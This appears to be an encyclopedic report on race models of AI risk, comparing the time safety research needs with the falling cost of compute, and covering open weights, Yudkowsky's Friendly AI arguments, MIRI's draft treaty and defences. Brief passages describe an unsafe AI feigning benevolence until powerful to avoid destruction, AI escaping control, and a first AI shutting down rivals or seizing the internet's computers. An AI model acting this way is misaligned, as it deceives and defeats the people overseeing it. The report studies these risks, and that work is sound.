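# Race models of AI development: safety research against the spread of cheap compute

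## The deadline model and the terms it uses

The deadline model treats the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) as a question of timing. Researchers are working on methods that would make very capable AI safe, while the cost of building AI of any given ability keeps falling. At some point an unregulated developer, meaning anyone able to build or modify AI whom no law, contract or norm effectively binds, will be able to afford a dangerous system. In this model, the outcome depends on whether the safety methods are ready before that happens. Yudkowsky (2008) proposed an early version in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

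The dangers are large ones, such as AI that helps its user design a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, or AI that escapes human control altogether.

### Compute, training and weights

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Developers feed the network very large amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This process is called training, and running the finished model to get answers is called inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, explains both in more detail. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable chips without paying for the training again.

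Training and inference both need compute. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that the word can mean either the physical infrastructure (chips, data centres and the electricity they use) or the number of operations it performs. Researchers usually count these operations in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

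Compute on this scale is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, gives a range that reaches into the billions. These figures are imprecise because developers have no standard method for deciding which activities to count, a problem that *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) addresses. What they count can change the figure several-fold. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, another US think tank, estimates that in early 2024 the final training run of a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, while the full cost, including earlier runs and experiments, was nearer $100 million.

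The frontier is the set of the most capable models that exist at a given date. Staying at the frontier costs more and more. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. But the cost of matching a fixed level of performance falls. Training a program to sort a standard set of photographs, called ImageNet, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

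These figures come from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, which also has a simple formal account of why both trends occur together. An investment of i dollars buys a number of operations, f_h(i), which depends on the price of hardware. Those operations yield a level of performance, which depends on how efficient the algorithms are. Performance is therefore

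p = f_a(f_h(i))

and both functions rise over time, as chips improve and as researchers find methods that need fewer operations. This has two consequences. The access effect is that a given level of performance needs a smaller investment, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance, which helps the largest developers as well. In the authors' illustration, a large company reaches some "Capability X" first, a mid-sized firm reaches it later, and eventually an individual can train a model that has it. By then the large company has moved on to something stronger. This spread of a capability from its first developer to many others is diffusion.

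Safety research is work meant to prevent AI development from causing harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the tendency of an AI system to use its abilities in line with human intentions and values. It also covers ways of examining how a model works internally, testing it for dangerous abilities, and stopping people from misusing it.

### The two dates

Let T_S be the number of months from today until safety methods are ready, and T_D the number of months until an unregulated developer can first afford a dangerous system. In the deadline model, the outcome depends only on whether T_S is smaller than T_D.

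A rough value for T_D follows from three numbers. Let C be what it would cost to build the dangerous system today, B the developer's budget, and h the halving time, the number of months in which the cost of a fixed level of AI performance falls by half. After t months the cost is C × 2^(−t/h). Setting this equal to B and solving for t gives

T_D = h × log2(C/B)

The logarithm is simply the number of times the cost must halve before it fits the budget.

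Suppose the system would cost $1 billion today and the developer has $10 million. The cost must fall by a factor of 100, which takes 6.64 halvings. This would take about 53 months if the cost halves every eight months, and about 80 months if it halves every twelve. If safety research needed another 60 months, it would finish about 7 months late with the eight-month halving time and about 20 months early with the twelve-month one.

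These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has established that a dangerous system would cost $1 billion, and estimates of the halving time differ a good deal. The formula is more useful for showing which errors matter. The deadline depends on C and B only through a logarithm, so even a large error in either moves it by a limited amount. If the true cost is $10 billion, the deadline comes 3.32 halvings later, or 27 months in the fast case. An error in h changes the whole period proportionally.

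If the developer's budget doubles every 24 months while the cost halves every 12, the deadline comes after 53 months, instead of 80 with a fixed budget. The deadline would be the same if the budget were fixed and the cost halved every eight months.

Published projections fit the same model. CNAS projected in 2024 that the cost of training a model of given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, which means halving roughly every six months. At that pace, the developer with $10 million could afford the $1 billion system after about 40 months. A November 2025 essay, *How powerful AI gets cheap*, considers a system that does not exist yet, an AI that matches human scientists, which by one estimate would take 10^35 FLOP to train. The essay projects that the effective compute a dollar buys will roughly triple each year, so the cost would halve every seven to eight months. At that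 rate, a leading company could afford the training run by the early 2030s, and the run would cost single-digit millions of dollars by the end of that decade.

In the essay, the decline also tapers off around 2040, as chips approach physical limits and the easier algorithmic improvements run out. A constant halving time is therefore a simplification, and over long periods it probably puts the deadline too early. It can also put the deadline too late. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) describes "computing overhang", in which computing power keeps growing for years while the right algorithms remain undiscovered. Once they are found, far more compute is available than they need, so the cost of a dangerous system drops to B at once rather than gradually.

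There is no comparable formula for T_S.

### When the weights get out

The unregulated developer often does not need to train the system from scratch, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. Some companies publish the weights of their models, and anyone can then download, run and modify them. These open-weight models are valuable to researchers and small firms, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists their distinct risks: the company that released them cannot recall them, users can remove their safeguards more easily, and they run where nobody is monitoring them.

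For someone who downloads the weights, the cost of training drops out of the calculation, and so does the formula. What counts instead is the lag, the time between the frontier reaching a capability and open-weight models reaching it. If the frontier reaches the dangerous level at date T_F and the lag is L, then

T_D = T_F + L

or the date from the cost formula, if that is earlier. In late 2025 the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the lag at less than a year. Imagine that a leading company builds a dangerous system today and that open-weight models match it in nine months. The deadline is then nine months away, and it makes no difference that training such a system would stay beyond a $10 million budget for years.

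The downloader still has to pay for inference, though that gets cheaper too. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level.

Theft could shorten the lag to almost nothing. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves, and *How powerful AI gets cheap* points out that the weights of a model that cost billions fit on a high-end thumb drive. A developer can also use distillation, training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. This requires some compute and access to the stronger model's answers, but not its weights.

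The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Society can use this time to prepare, for instance by repairing vulnerable software or stockpiling vaccines. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call it a "critical period" and regard it as decisive for how well such measures work. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, an essay from February 2026, argues that it hardly matters whether open models trail by three months or eighteen, since either way the wait is only "a countdown". This seems to dismiss the buffer too quickly, because eighteen months of preparation is worth a good deal more than three.

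### Deadlines and rival races

An "AI race" usually means a contest between companies or countries to build the most capable system first, in which each may give up some safety for speed. This report calls that a rival race, to distinguish it from the deadline model's race between safety research and the spread of cheap compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the pace of development can push developers to put speed ahead of managing risk.

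In a rival race the danger comes from the leaders, who are few and easy to identify and could in principle agree to slow down, whereas in the deadline model it comes from followers. Even if every leading company behaved perfectly and kept its weights secure, the access effect would still bring the same capabilities within reach of others, as Heim and Pilz stress. An agreement among the leaders might therefore end the rival race without removing the deadline, though it would perhaps delay it, since the leaders also discover many of the algorithms that make AI cheaper.

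The two can make each other worse. A rival race brings T_F forward, so open-weight models also catch up sooner. It may also draw researchers and compute away from safety, which delays T_S. By Pilz and colleagues' reasoning, the largest developers will usually be the first to encounter a dangerous capability. A catastrophe could therefore happen at the frontier well before T_D, a possibility that the deadline model alone does not account for.

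### What has to be true

The comparison of T_S with T_D is only as good as the assumptions behind it. There are five, and each is open to dispute.

The deadline model needs a known danger threshold, because without one neither C nor T_F has a definite value. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) places the threshold at the point where AI agents can do a large part of AI research by themselves, and calls it "a natural deadline" for having safety measures in place. But abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and developers may not notice them until a model is already in wide use. Danger may also accumulate without any threshold. A state hazard is present every month a given AI is in use, while a step hazard comes with each advance to a stronger AI. The simplest deadline model has a single step hazard, at T_D, and no risk before it.

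The model also assumes that nobody controls the deadline. If governments or companies can lengthen h or L, then T_D is partly a matter of choice. Many people in the industry think that the pace at the frontier, at least, can be chosen. In an open letter, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) responds to that letter. *We need a hardware moratorium now* accepts that there is a deadline and proposes to prevent it from arriving through limits on chip manufacturing. CNAS was less hopeful about chip controls. It estimated that developers cut off from better hardware would trail the frontier by only two to three years, provided that new algorithms continued to circulate.

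T_S is a date only if safety work can be finished. Perhaps each month of research only makes catastrophe somewhat less likely, by an amount that can be called its safety productivity, and the problem is never solved. Some of the work may also be impossible to do early. One paper argues that certain questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, will only come up once its builders are close to having it.

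The relevant developers then have to adopt the result. This is a problem for the deadline model, which centres on a developer who is not bound by any rules and may have no reason to use a safety method. One answer is that most such developers are careless rather than malicious, and will use a safe method if it is cheap and comes with the tools they already have. Another is that they need not adopt anything, provided that responsible developers have by then built safe and more powerful systems that they can use for defence. The two answers require different kinds of research, and T_S may fall on a different date for each.

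Finally, the model requires that one defector be enough to cause a catastrophe. If so, B is the budget of the richest unregulated developer willing to take the risk, not the average budget. If one defector can do only limited damage, T_D marks the start of a period of more frequent accidents and attacks, which society may or may not be able to absorb. How much damage a defector can do depends heavily on the field. Pilz and colleagues expect that stronger models could find and fix software flaws before weaker models exploit them, but warn that in biotechnology the attacker may keep the advantage even against a defender with better AI.

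## The argument that safety work has a deadline set by cheap computing

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small US non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. His 2008 chapter is about what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for people and stay good as the system rewrites itself. He argued that someone had to work out how to build Friendly AI before anyone built another kind of powerful AI, and that cheaper computers were bringing the other kind closer without helping anyone work out how to build Friendly AI.

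### Hardware in place of understanding

Yudkowsky argued that the better their computers are, the less researchers need to understand intelligence in order to build it. Forecasters at the time often asked how much computing power a machine would need to match a human brain, but he asked how much understanding researchers would need with the computers they had. Researchers with modest hardware need a good theory, but given vast hardware they can combine techniques they do not understand, try many variants and keep whatever works. His extreme case is natural selection, which produced human intelligence without any understanding, by keeping useful random mutations over what was in effect an enormous amount of computation.

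He saw no reason why more computing power should also make it easier to give an AI good goals. A trial-and-error search can select for performance because tests measure performance, but goals are harder to test. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) warned that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it became powerful, since people would otherwise destroy it.

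Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Yudkowsky's chapter has a joke version, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point" every eighteen months. His serious claim is that any technology that adds to the world's computing power does harm on balance, because cheap computing makes powerful AI that is not Friendly more likely. Humanity can survive the other two outcomes, failing to build AI and building Friendly AI. He still expected that the first people to build unFriendly AI would need an enormous effort to do it.

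Yudkowsky could imagine governments regulating a few extremely expensive supercomputers, but he would not have relied on it, because laptops eventually match the supercomputers of earlier years. Governments can control nuclear weapons by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, but the raw material of AI is already in phones and dishwashers, and only the knowledge of how to use it is missing. He compared this to a world in which cars and ships already ran on lumps of enriched uranium before the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. He would not have campaigned for limits on supercomputers, but he would not have fought hard against them either, since he did not expect Friendly AI researchers to need such machines.

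That last expectation now looks wrong. Much of today's safety research involves examining and testing large models, which requires access to the models and the chips to run them. Even in 2010, Yudkowsky and his co-authors wrote that it would become easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI came closer. So cheap compute probably does help safety research. The argument can still hold if cheap compute helps the people building AI more than it helps safety researchers.

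The argument also depends on safety research taking a long time. Yudkowsky thought that the foundations would take years or decades, and that Friendliness could not be added to a finished design. His "nightmare scenario" was that the field would accumulate powerful, public techniques that could be combined into unfriendly AI but not adapted for Friendly AI without redoing thirty years of work. He named neural networks as a technique whose inventors had not been thinking about Friendliness and whose users cannot see how it reaches its decisions. The field later built its most capable systems from neural networks, and it is still an open question whether researchers can make them safe without starting again.

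### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky sorted the possible responses to a global risk by how many people have to cooperate:

- A local strategy needs one group with enough talent, money and determination to finish a particular task.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large existing body, such as a legislature, an electorate or the United Nations.
- A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because one person or small group that refuses can bring about the catastrophe anyway.

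He dismissed unanimous strategies as unworkable. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed after decades of campaigning and some luck, though history books tend to leave out the many movements that failed. Local strategies are usually the most practical, because raising $100 million is hard but far easier than changing politics worldwide.

One well-funded laboratory can speed up a technology, but slowing it down requires most governments and funders to hold back, because progress comes from many places at once. Stopping it requires everyone to hold back, since a single group that continues may eventually succeed. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. Suppose each new AI project has a 1% chance of producing a fatal system, and nothing ever prevents the next project. The chance of surviving n projects is 0.99^n, which is 37% after 100 projects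 and less than 1% after 500. A slowdown spreads those projects over more years without changing either figure, so it helps only if researchers use the extra years to reduce the 1% risk.

Slowing and stopping a technology are less distinct than this suggests. A large coalition could halt a technology without everyone's consent if it were willing to use sanctions or force against the holdouts, although this would be extremely dangerous if one of them had nuclear weapons. The coalition would also have to find the holdouts, which seems feasible if dangerous AI requires a huge data centre but close to hopeless if it runs on a few ordinary machines.

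Yudkowsky did not expect any technology to stop altogether, so he asked which should come first. He wanted Friendly AI to precede molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical construction of machines atom by atom. Nanotechnology's first products would include immensely powerful computers, which would seem to be among the safest. Even if a responsible consortium prevented all of nanotechnology's direct dangers, someone could use such a computer to build an unfriendly AI by brute force.

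### The first-mover effect

How many people have to cooperate depends on what a single AI can do. If the first AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from an unfriendly minority, then ordinary regulation may be enough. Laws could require researchers to publish their safety methods and penalise those whose systems cause damage, and the world would survive the mistakes. Yudkowsky thought that the technology determines whether these conditions hold, and that people cannot choose it.

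He thought that a first-mover effect was more likely, in which the outcome depends mainly on the first AI to cross some threshold of ability. This requires that the first AI be able to wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, and to prevent hostile AIs from appearing or doing harm if it is Friendly. A local strategy is then enough in principle, since one group could protect everyone by building one safe AI. But the group would have to succeed on its first attempt, before anyone else finished an AI built to a lower standard.

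One candidate for the threshold is the point at which an AI's improvements to itself become self-sustaining. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists added uranium and graphite steadily, layer by layer, and the reaction became self-sustaining when the average number of new fissions per fission, k, passed 1.

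Let k be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k is 0.9994, one improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667, before the process dies out, but if k is 1.0006, the process continues indefinitely.

Growth can still be slow when k is just above 1. At k = 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 rounds. Each round in Fermi's reactor lasted about a tenth of a second, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. If each round of an AI's self-improvement took a day, doubling would take more than three years. An AI may also use up the easiest improvements first, as Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged in 2010, and this would lower k. A sudden explosion therefore needs short rounds as well as a k that stays above 1, and the reactor comparison gives no reason to expect either.

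Yudkowsky gives examples of other possible thresholds. In one, an AI works out how proteins fold three days before its rival does, reaches nanotechnology six hours ahead, and uses its faster machinery to shut the rival down. In another, the first AI to take over the internet's computers keeps everyone else off them.

Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely but did not claim to be very confident. He argued that planning for them was reasonable even if he was wrong, because methods that keep a fast-growing AI safe should also work on a slow-growing one, while a plan made for slow growth would fail catastrophically if growth turned out to be fast. He therefore aimed to make the first AI Friendly, and to switch to making most AIs Friendly if no jump came.

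### Late software and abundant hardware

In October 2010 Carl Shulman, of the Singularity Institute, and Anders Sandberg gave a talk on what happens if software, rather than hardware, holds AI back. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised it. By "singularity" he meant the arrival of AI that sets off an intelligence explosion. The two started from an argument that several other writers had made:

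1. Moore's law will produce cheap chips with the computing power of a human brain by, for example, 2040.
2. Given such chips, researchers will need at most three decades to build human-level AI.
3. That AI will set off an intelligence explosion, by 2070 at the latest.

They found the first step quite plausible, the third moderately so, and the second doubtful. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often produced larger jumps. Perhaps progress in AI depended on rare insights that extra researchers could not do much to speed up.

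Sandberg then compared two cases. If software is easy, the first human-level AI appears as soon as somebody can afford to run it on one of the largest computers in the world. There is little spare capacity for more copies, so at first the explosion can go no faster than hardware improves. If software is hard, the missing insight comes late, after the build-up of the compute overhang, which the 2010 paper from the Singularity Institute called "a glut of hardware". Researchers can then run many copies of the AI at once, or one very fast copy.

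If the insight comes d months after the hardware became affordable, and the price of an operation halves every g months, the same budget then buys 2^(d/g) times the computing power that the AI needs. This multiple is the size of the overhang. With g at 24 months, a ten-year delay gives enough computing power for 32 copies of the AI, and a twenty-year delay enough for 1,024. This is why early singularities are "softer", and why Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth.

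This requires changing the deadline model so that T_D is the later of two dates, when an unregulated developer can afford the hardware and when the necessary method is known. If the method comes last, cheap compute no longer sets the deadline, but it determines how abruptly things change afterwards. Safety researchers would then have more years in total but less warning. Sandberg expected that most societies would be unprepared, that there would be little time to make the AI docile, and that developers would be tempted to give up safety to be first.

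Sandberg drew policy ideas from this but was not optimistic about them. Institutions could prepare for a late breakthrough, or perhaps even slow Moore's law, but few people would pay for protection against a technology that seemed to be making no progress. Alternatively, researchers could remove the obstacles in software now, or speed up brain emulation, the running of a scanned human brain on a computer. Emulation research might also produce insights that led to AI sooner, which he thought would be relatively good, since early AI would still be short of hardware. His reasoning can therefore favour hastening insights that someone following the simple deadline model would want to delay.

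Events since 2010 look more like the easy-software case. Sandberg noted some benefit from hardware in several fields, including text and vision, and neural networks trained with huge amounts of compute later did very well in those two. The leading developers now spend a great deal on each new model. Some overhang still remains, because training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy, so the chips that trained it can run many copies as soon as it is finished.

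### The plan to build it first

The Singularity Institute concluded that somebody should build Friendly AI before anyone built unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a global treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the competitive advantage it would bring. In a video that first appeared in 2011, Yudkowsky summed up the institute's reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

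Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had argued against this plan since 2004. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025) argued that the plan was bad even setting aside what people have since learned about the difficulty of alignment, because a small team working quickly and in secret cannot trust its own checking. Dai compared the problem with cryptography, where some published security proofs have failed years later because of a mistaken assumption, even though everyone had a chance to attack them. Cryptography is also much simpler and better understood than Friendly AI.

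Dai also objected that a team building the decisive AI would have to settle deep questions about what is good, more or less by itself. He could not see how a fast, secret project could legitimately decide what the AI should do. He thought Yudkowsky was overconfident, and that it was lucky MIRI's ideas had fallen well short of working. If they had nearly worked, he wrote, MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

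MIRI later considered a more limited AI that would perform one decisive task and stop. A common example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on. Dai replied that everyone would start making new GPUs the next day, and the race would resume.

Several people defended the plan in the discussion of Dai's post. One doubted that the plan had sped up the race much, since the founders of Google DeepMind probably expected the institute to fail, and thought Yudkowsky's publicity might have done more to speed it up. Dai says that a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000 introduced Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, to the idea of AGI, and that Yudkowsky later introduced the company's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. The commenter also rejected Dai's old alternative of delaying AI while using cloning or embryo selection to produce more geniuses, because more geniuses would advance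 dangerous AI as well as safe AI.

Another commenter defended the plan as conditional, since the team would work on the problem and build only if it found a solution. That is reasonable if the team can tell a real solution from a mistaken one, which Dai disputes. A deadline makes this problem worse because T_S must include the time needed to check the solution, and a team that believes its rivals are close has an incentive to cut the checking short. MIRI eventually dropped the plan, mainly because alignment looked too difficult, and some people who had raced in the name of safety later regretted doing so.

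### How little compute might be enough

People who make the case today put more weight on know-how than Yudkowsky did in 2008. AI techniques are often simple once someone has discovered them, and they spread through papers, conference conversations and researchers who change jobs. Many engineers may already have a fair idea of what current systems lack, such as the ability to keep learning or to stick to a long plan, and of several ways to add it. If so, the main obstacle for most of them is paying for compute.

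With enough compute, ideas may not even be necessary, because a fairly simple program could imitate evolution in a large simulated environment until something intelligent appeared. Nobody has enough compute for this now, though a few more decades of growth might provide it. Almost nobody expects AI to take that long, because better methods exist. Still, the possibility sets a rough outer limit on the deadline, as long as compute keeps getting cheaper.

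Compute may not keep getting cheaper for everyone. Each additional chip has usually been worth less to a large buyer than the last, which leaves some for smaller customers. But a company with exclusive access to very capable AI might find every additional chip worth as much as the one before, and outbid the rest of the market. An unregulated developer could then find compute harder to afford even as it became cheaper to make. A few very large companies already buy most of the newest chips.

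*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) takes up an older scenario known as "brain in a box in a basement". A small team uses very little compute to build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent, meaning far beyond human ability, within days, weeks or perhaps months. Steven Byrnes does not expect today's large language models, the neural networks trained mainly on text that power chatbots, to become superintelligent. He expects a different kind of AI to become superintelligent and to need far less computing. On that view, the hardware is already affordable and only the idea is missing, so the falling price of computing does not set a deadline for safety work.

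One objection is that someone would have found such a powerful method by now. In a passage quoted in a reply to *Foom and Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has its thickest part closer to the hands. These are weak precedents, because far fewer people were trying to improve suitcases than are now trying to improve AI. But many AI researchers work on variations of the same approach, so the search may be narrower than their numbers suggest.

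Some critics of Byrnes accept that a new approach is possible but still expect the change to take six months to a few years, because they think compute will drive progress in that approach too. Others argue that one or two GPUs could not reproduce the brain's dense long-distance connections, however fast they performed arithmetic. A better design may also show its advantage only at scale, so a researcher with little compute might have the right idea and get unremarkable results. For example, the transformer, the network behind current language models, beats older designs at recognising images only once the task is hard enough.

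So far, large companies with a great deal of compute, rather than individuals working in basements, have reached each new frontier first. This leaves an adaptation buffer, a period in which society can prepare before others follow. A breakthrough that needed little compute might leave no such buffer, and limits on large data centres would not delay it.

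## Arguments against treating AI risk as a race against a clock

The price of computing falls because a few companies build better chips and researchers publish more efficient methods. Governments could slow both, which would make T_D depend partly on policy. Yudkowsky instead treated the falling price as something that safety researchers had to work around.

### Slowing the chips

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the case for regulating hardware in *Slowing Moore's Law*. A leading chip factory, or fab, cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and by 2017 estimates for the next one from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had reached $20 billion. Few companies can afford to build one. Twenty manufacturers made chips with features 130 nanometres wide, an old standard, but by 2012 only five were making them at 20 to 22 nanometres.

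A regulator would therefore need to deal with only a handful of firms, and their fabs would be hard to hide because a fab can draw 60 megawatts of power. Branwen also doubts that production would move to small workshops, because chip-making gets cheaper with scale and experience. Splitting it up would raise prices, which is what the regulator wants.

Nobody has seriously tried to slow Moore's law, and governments have mostly subsidised it. The nearest thing to a test was an accident in October 2011, when floods in Thailand hit the centre of an industry that made a quarter of the world's hard drives. The price of storage had been halving every year, and Branwen estimates that the floods set this decline back by about two years, with no sign of a later catch-up. The backup company Backblaze did not pay as little per gigabyte as it had before the floods until September 2013. The floods may not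 be the only cause, because hard-drive makers were also merging at the time, leaving only three firms.

Branwen points out that slowing chip progress would hurt poorer countries most and that slower economic growth leads to deaths, and does not claim to have shown that anyone should do it. The essay is mainly about delaying brain emulation, which needs an enormous amount of hardware. Branwen thought that AI built from scratch might need much less, in which case chip controls would delay it less.

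The cost of AI depends on both chips and algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year. Suppose the price of an operation also halves every 24 months. The cost of that performance then halves every 5.8 months, and after about 38 months a developer with $10 million can afford a system that initially cost $1 billion. The wait would grow to only about 50 months if chip prices stopped falling, but to about 13 years if algorithms stopped improving instead.

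On these numbers, efforts to delay the deadline should focus more on research than on chips. One option is to publish less. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suggests that journals could check a result and record who found it first without printing the details, much as Szilard and other physicists arranged in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

### MIRI's draft treaty

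Scher and his co-authors work at MIRI, the institute that once planned to build Friendly AI itself. It now wants governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence, for decades if necessary. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues work out in much more detail how governments could enforce one. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and these would be its main rules:

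- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about three times as much.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Anyone with more than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, or the equivalent must keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
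- Governments track new chips from the factory and search for those already sold.
- Nobody may do research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars are exempt.

The limits on chips would help enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so a banned training run on unmonitored chips would be very slow. Governments would enforce the research ban through interviews, informers and intelligence work. The paper argues that this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The coalition would first use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join, and could then disrupt their projects.

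The usual reply is that enforcement gets harder every year. If the operations needed for a given level of AI fall threefold annually, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100s, the limit would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, and later to an ordinary home computer. Scher and colleagues concede this, and are unsure whether anyone could monitor home computers, which they think would be wrong to try. For this reason they would also restrict research, but a single discovery could still upset the plan. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

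The treaty therefore depends on its research ban, which is probably the hardest part to verify, because a researcher with a good idea can work on it without a data centre. A ban would at least end large-scale investment in new methods, which might be enough if progress requires many expensive experiments. It would do much less against the kind of AI that Byrnes expects, which needs little compute. Manufacturers could also build expensive AI chips to run only approved software, as phones and game consoles already do. Critics find this more intrusive than a locked phone, which people can avoid by buying a different machine.

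Yudkowsky anticipated the problem in a 2022 essay that Grace quotes. He wrote that if the most powerful developers all held back, this "just delays this time limit – it does not lift it", unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely everywhere. The treaty is an attempt to bring about most of that halt. It is also close to the unanimous strategy he had dismissed in 2008, except that the coalition would pressure anyone who refused.

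Grace thinks people who make this argument tend to treat any temporary delay as worthless. A rule that stops most dangerous projects for ten years still gives safety researchers that time to work.

The treaty proposal also faces a political obstacle, since it acknowledges that neither the US nor the Chinese government is now willing to sign. It suggests starting with smaller steps. By its estimate, a US pause alone would gain perhaps six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a US–Chinese pause without wider enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds a gap in the underlying argument, which the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents to the public on MIRI's behalf. The book argues much more fully that superintelligence is dangerous than that a treaty is the best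 remedy or that governments must adopt it now.

### Who will use the safety methods?

Even if safety researchers finish in time, their work protects nobody from a developer who ignores it. There are three ways around this adoption gap, and each requires the research to do something different.

A responsible developer could build a safe AI early and use it to guard against dangerous ones. The guardian would have to find every dangerous project and stay ahead of them all for as long as the danger lasted. This plan would also bring the deadline forward, because safety methods would have to be ready when frontier AI first reached the guardian's level. That could be long before an unregulated developer could afford to build anything dangerous. Whoever controlled the guardian would have extraordinary power. Scher and colleagues expect that on the present course, between one and ten people would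 control a superintelligence. It is also unclear what the guardian should do. Dai objects to destroying the world's GPUs because everyone would start making new ones the next day, and the same objection applies to any task that an AI performs once before stopping.

Alternatively, researchers could develop safety methods that nearly everyone adopts because they require almost no extra resources and work for developers who do not understand them. The methods need not reach everyone to be useful, as an example from Grace shows. Two developers, Alice and Bob, are trying to build AGI. Unsafe AGI has a 7% chance of destroying the world. Bob does no safety research, but Alice's helps him half as much as it helps her. If Alice also ignores safety, she has an even chance of finishing first, and if she works only on safety, she is certain to lose. In Grace's model, she should still work only on safety.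 If half the protection means half the risk, the chance of disaster when Bob wins is then 3.5%, compared with 7% if both developers ignore safety. The model also includes a small chance that Bob would use a safe AGI badly, but this matters less.

The result depends on Bob using Alice's work. If he ignored it completely, her research would achieve nothing in this model, because she would never finish first. Cheap safety also does not help with people who want the dangerous behaviour. Someone using an AI to design a biological weapon will remove a safeguard even if it is free.

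The remaining possibility is to let dangerous AI spread and build defences that can cope with it. Defenders would need access to strong AI before attackers had it, and enough time to use its discoveries. Scher and colleagues do not expect this to be enough. They suggest that some technologies, such as biological weapons, may permanently favour the attacker. With others, defenders might win eventually but face a dangerous period first, for instance while they repair the software that runs power grids and hospitals. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

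This argument is persuasive largely because many technologies are involved. If AI makes ten new kinds of attack possible, and society has an independent 90% chance of coping with each, its chance of coping with all ten is only 35%. But the chances are probably not independent, since a society that is good at spotting one kind of attack will often be good at spotting others. Also, not every failure would be a catastrophe.

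Which approach looks best depends on the danger. Cheap safety methods should help most with accidents, and defences should help most with familiar kinds of attack. Neither offers much protection from a superintelligent system that nobody controls, so the people who most fear that outcome tend to favour either a guardian or a ban.

### Safety research without a finish line

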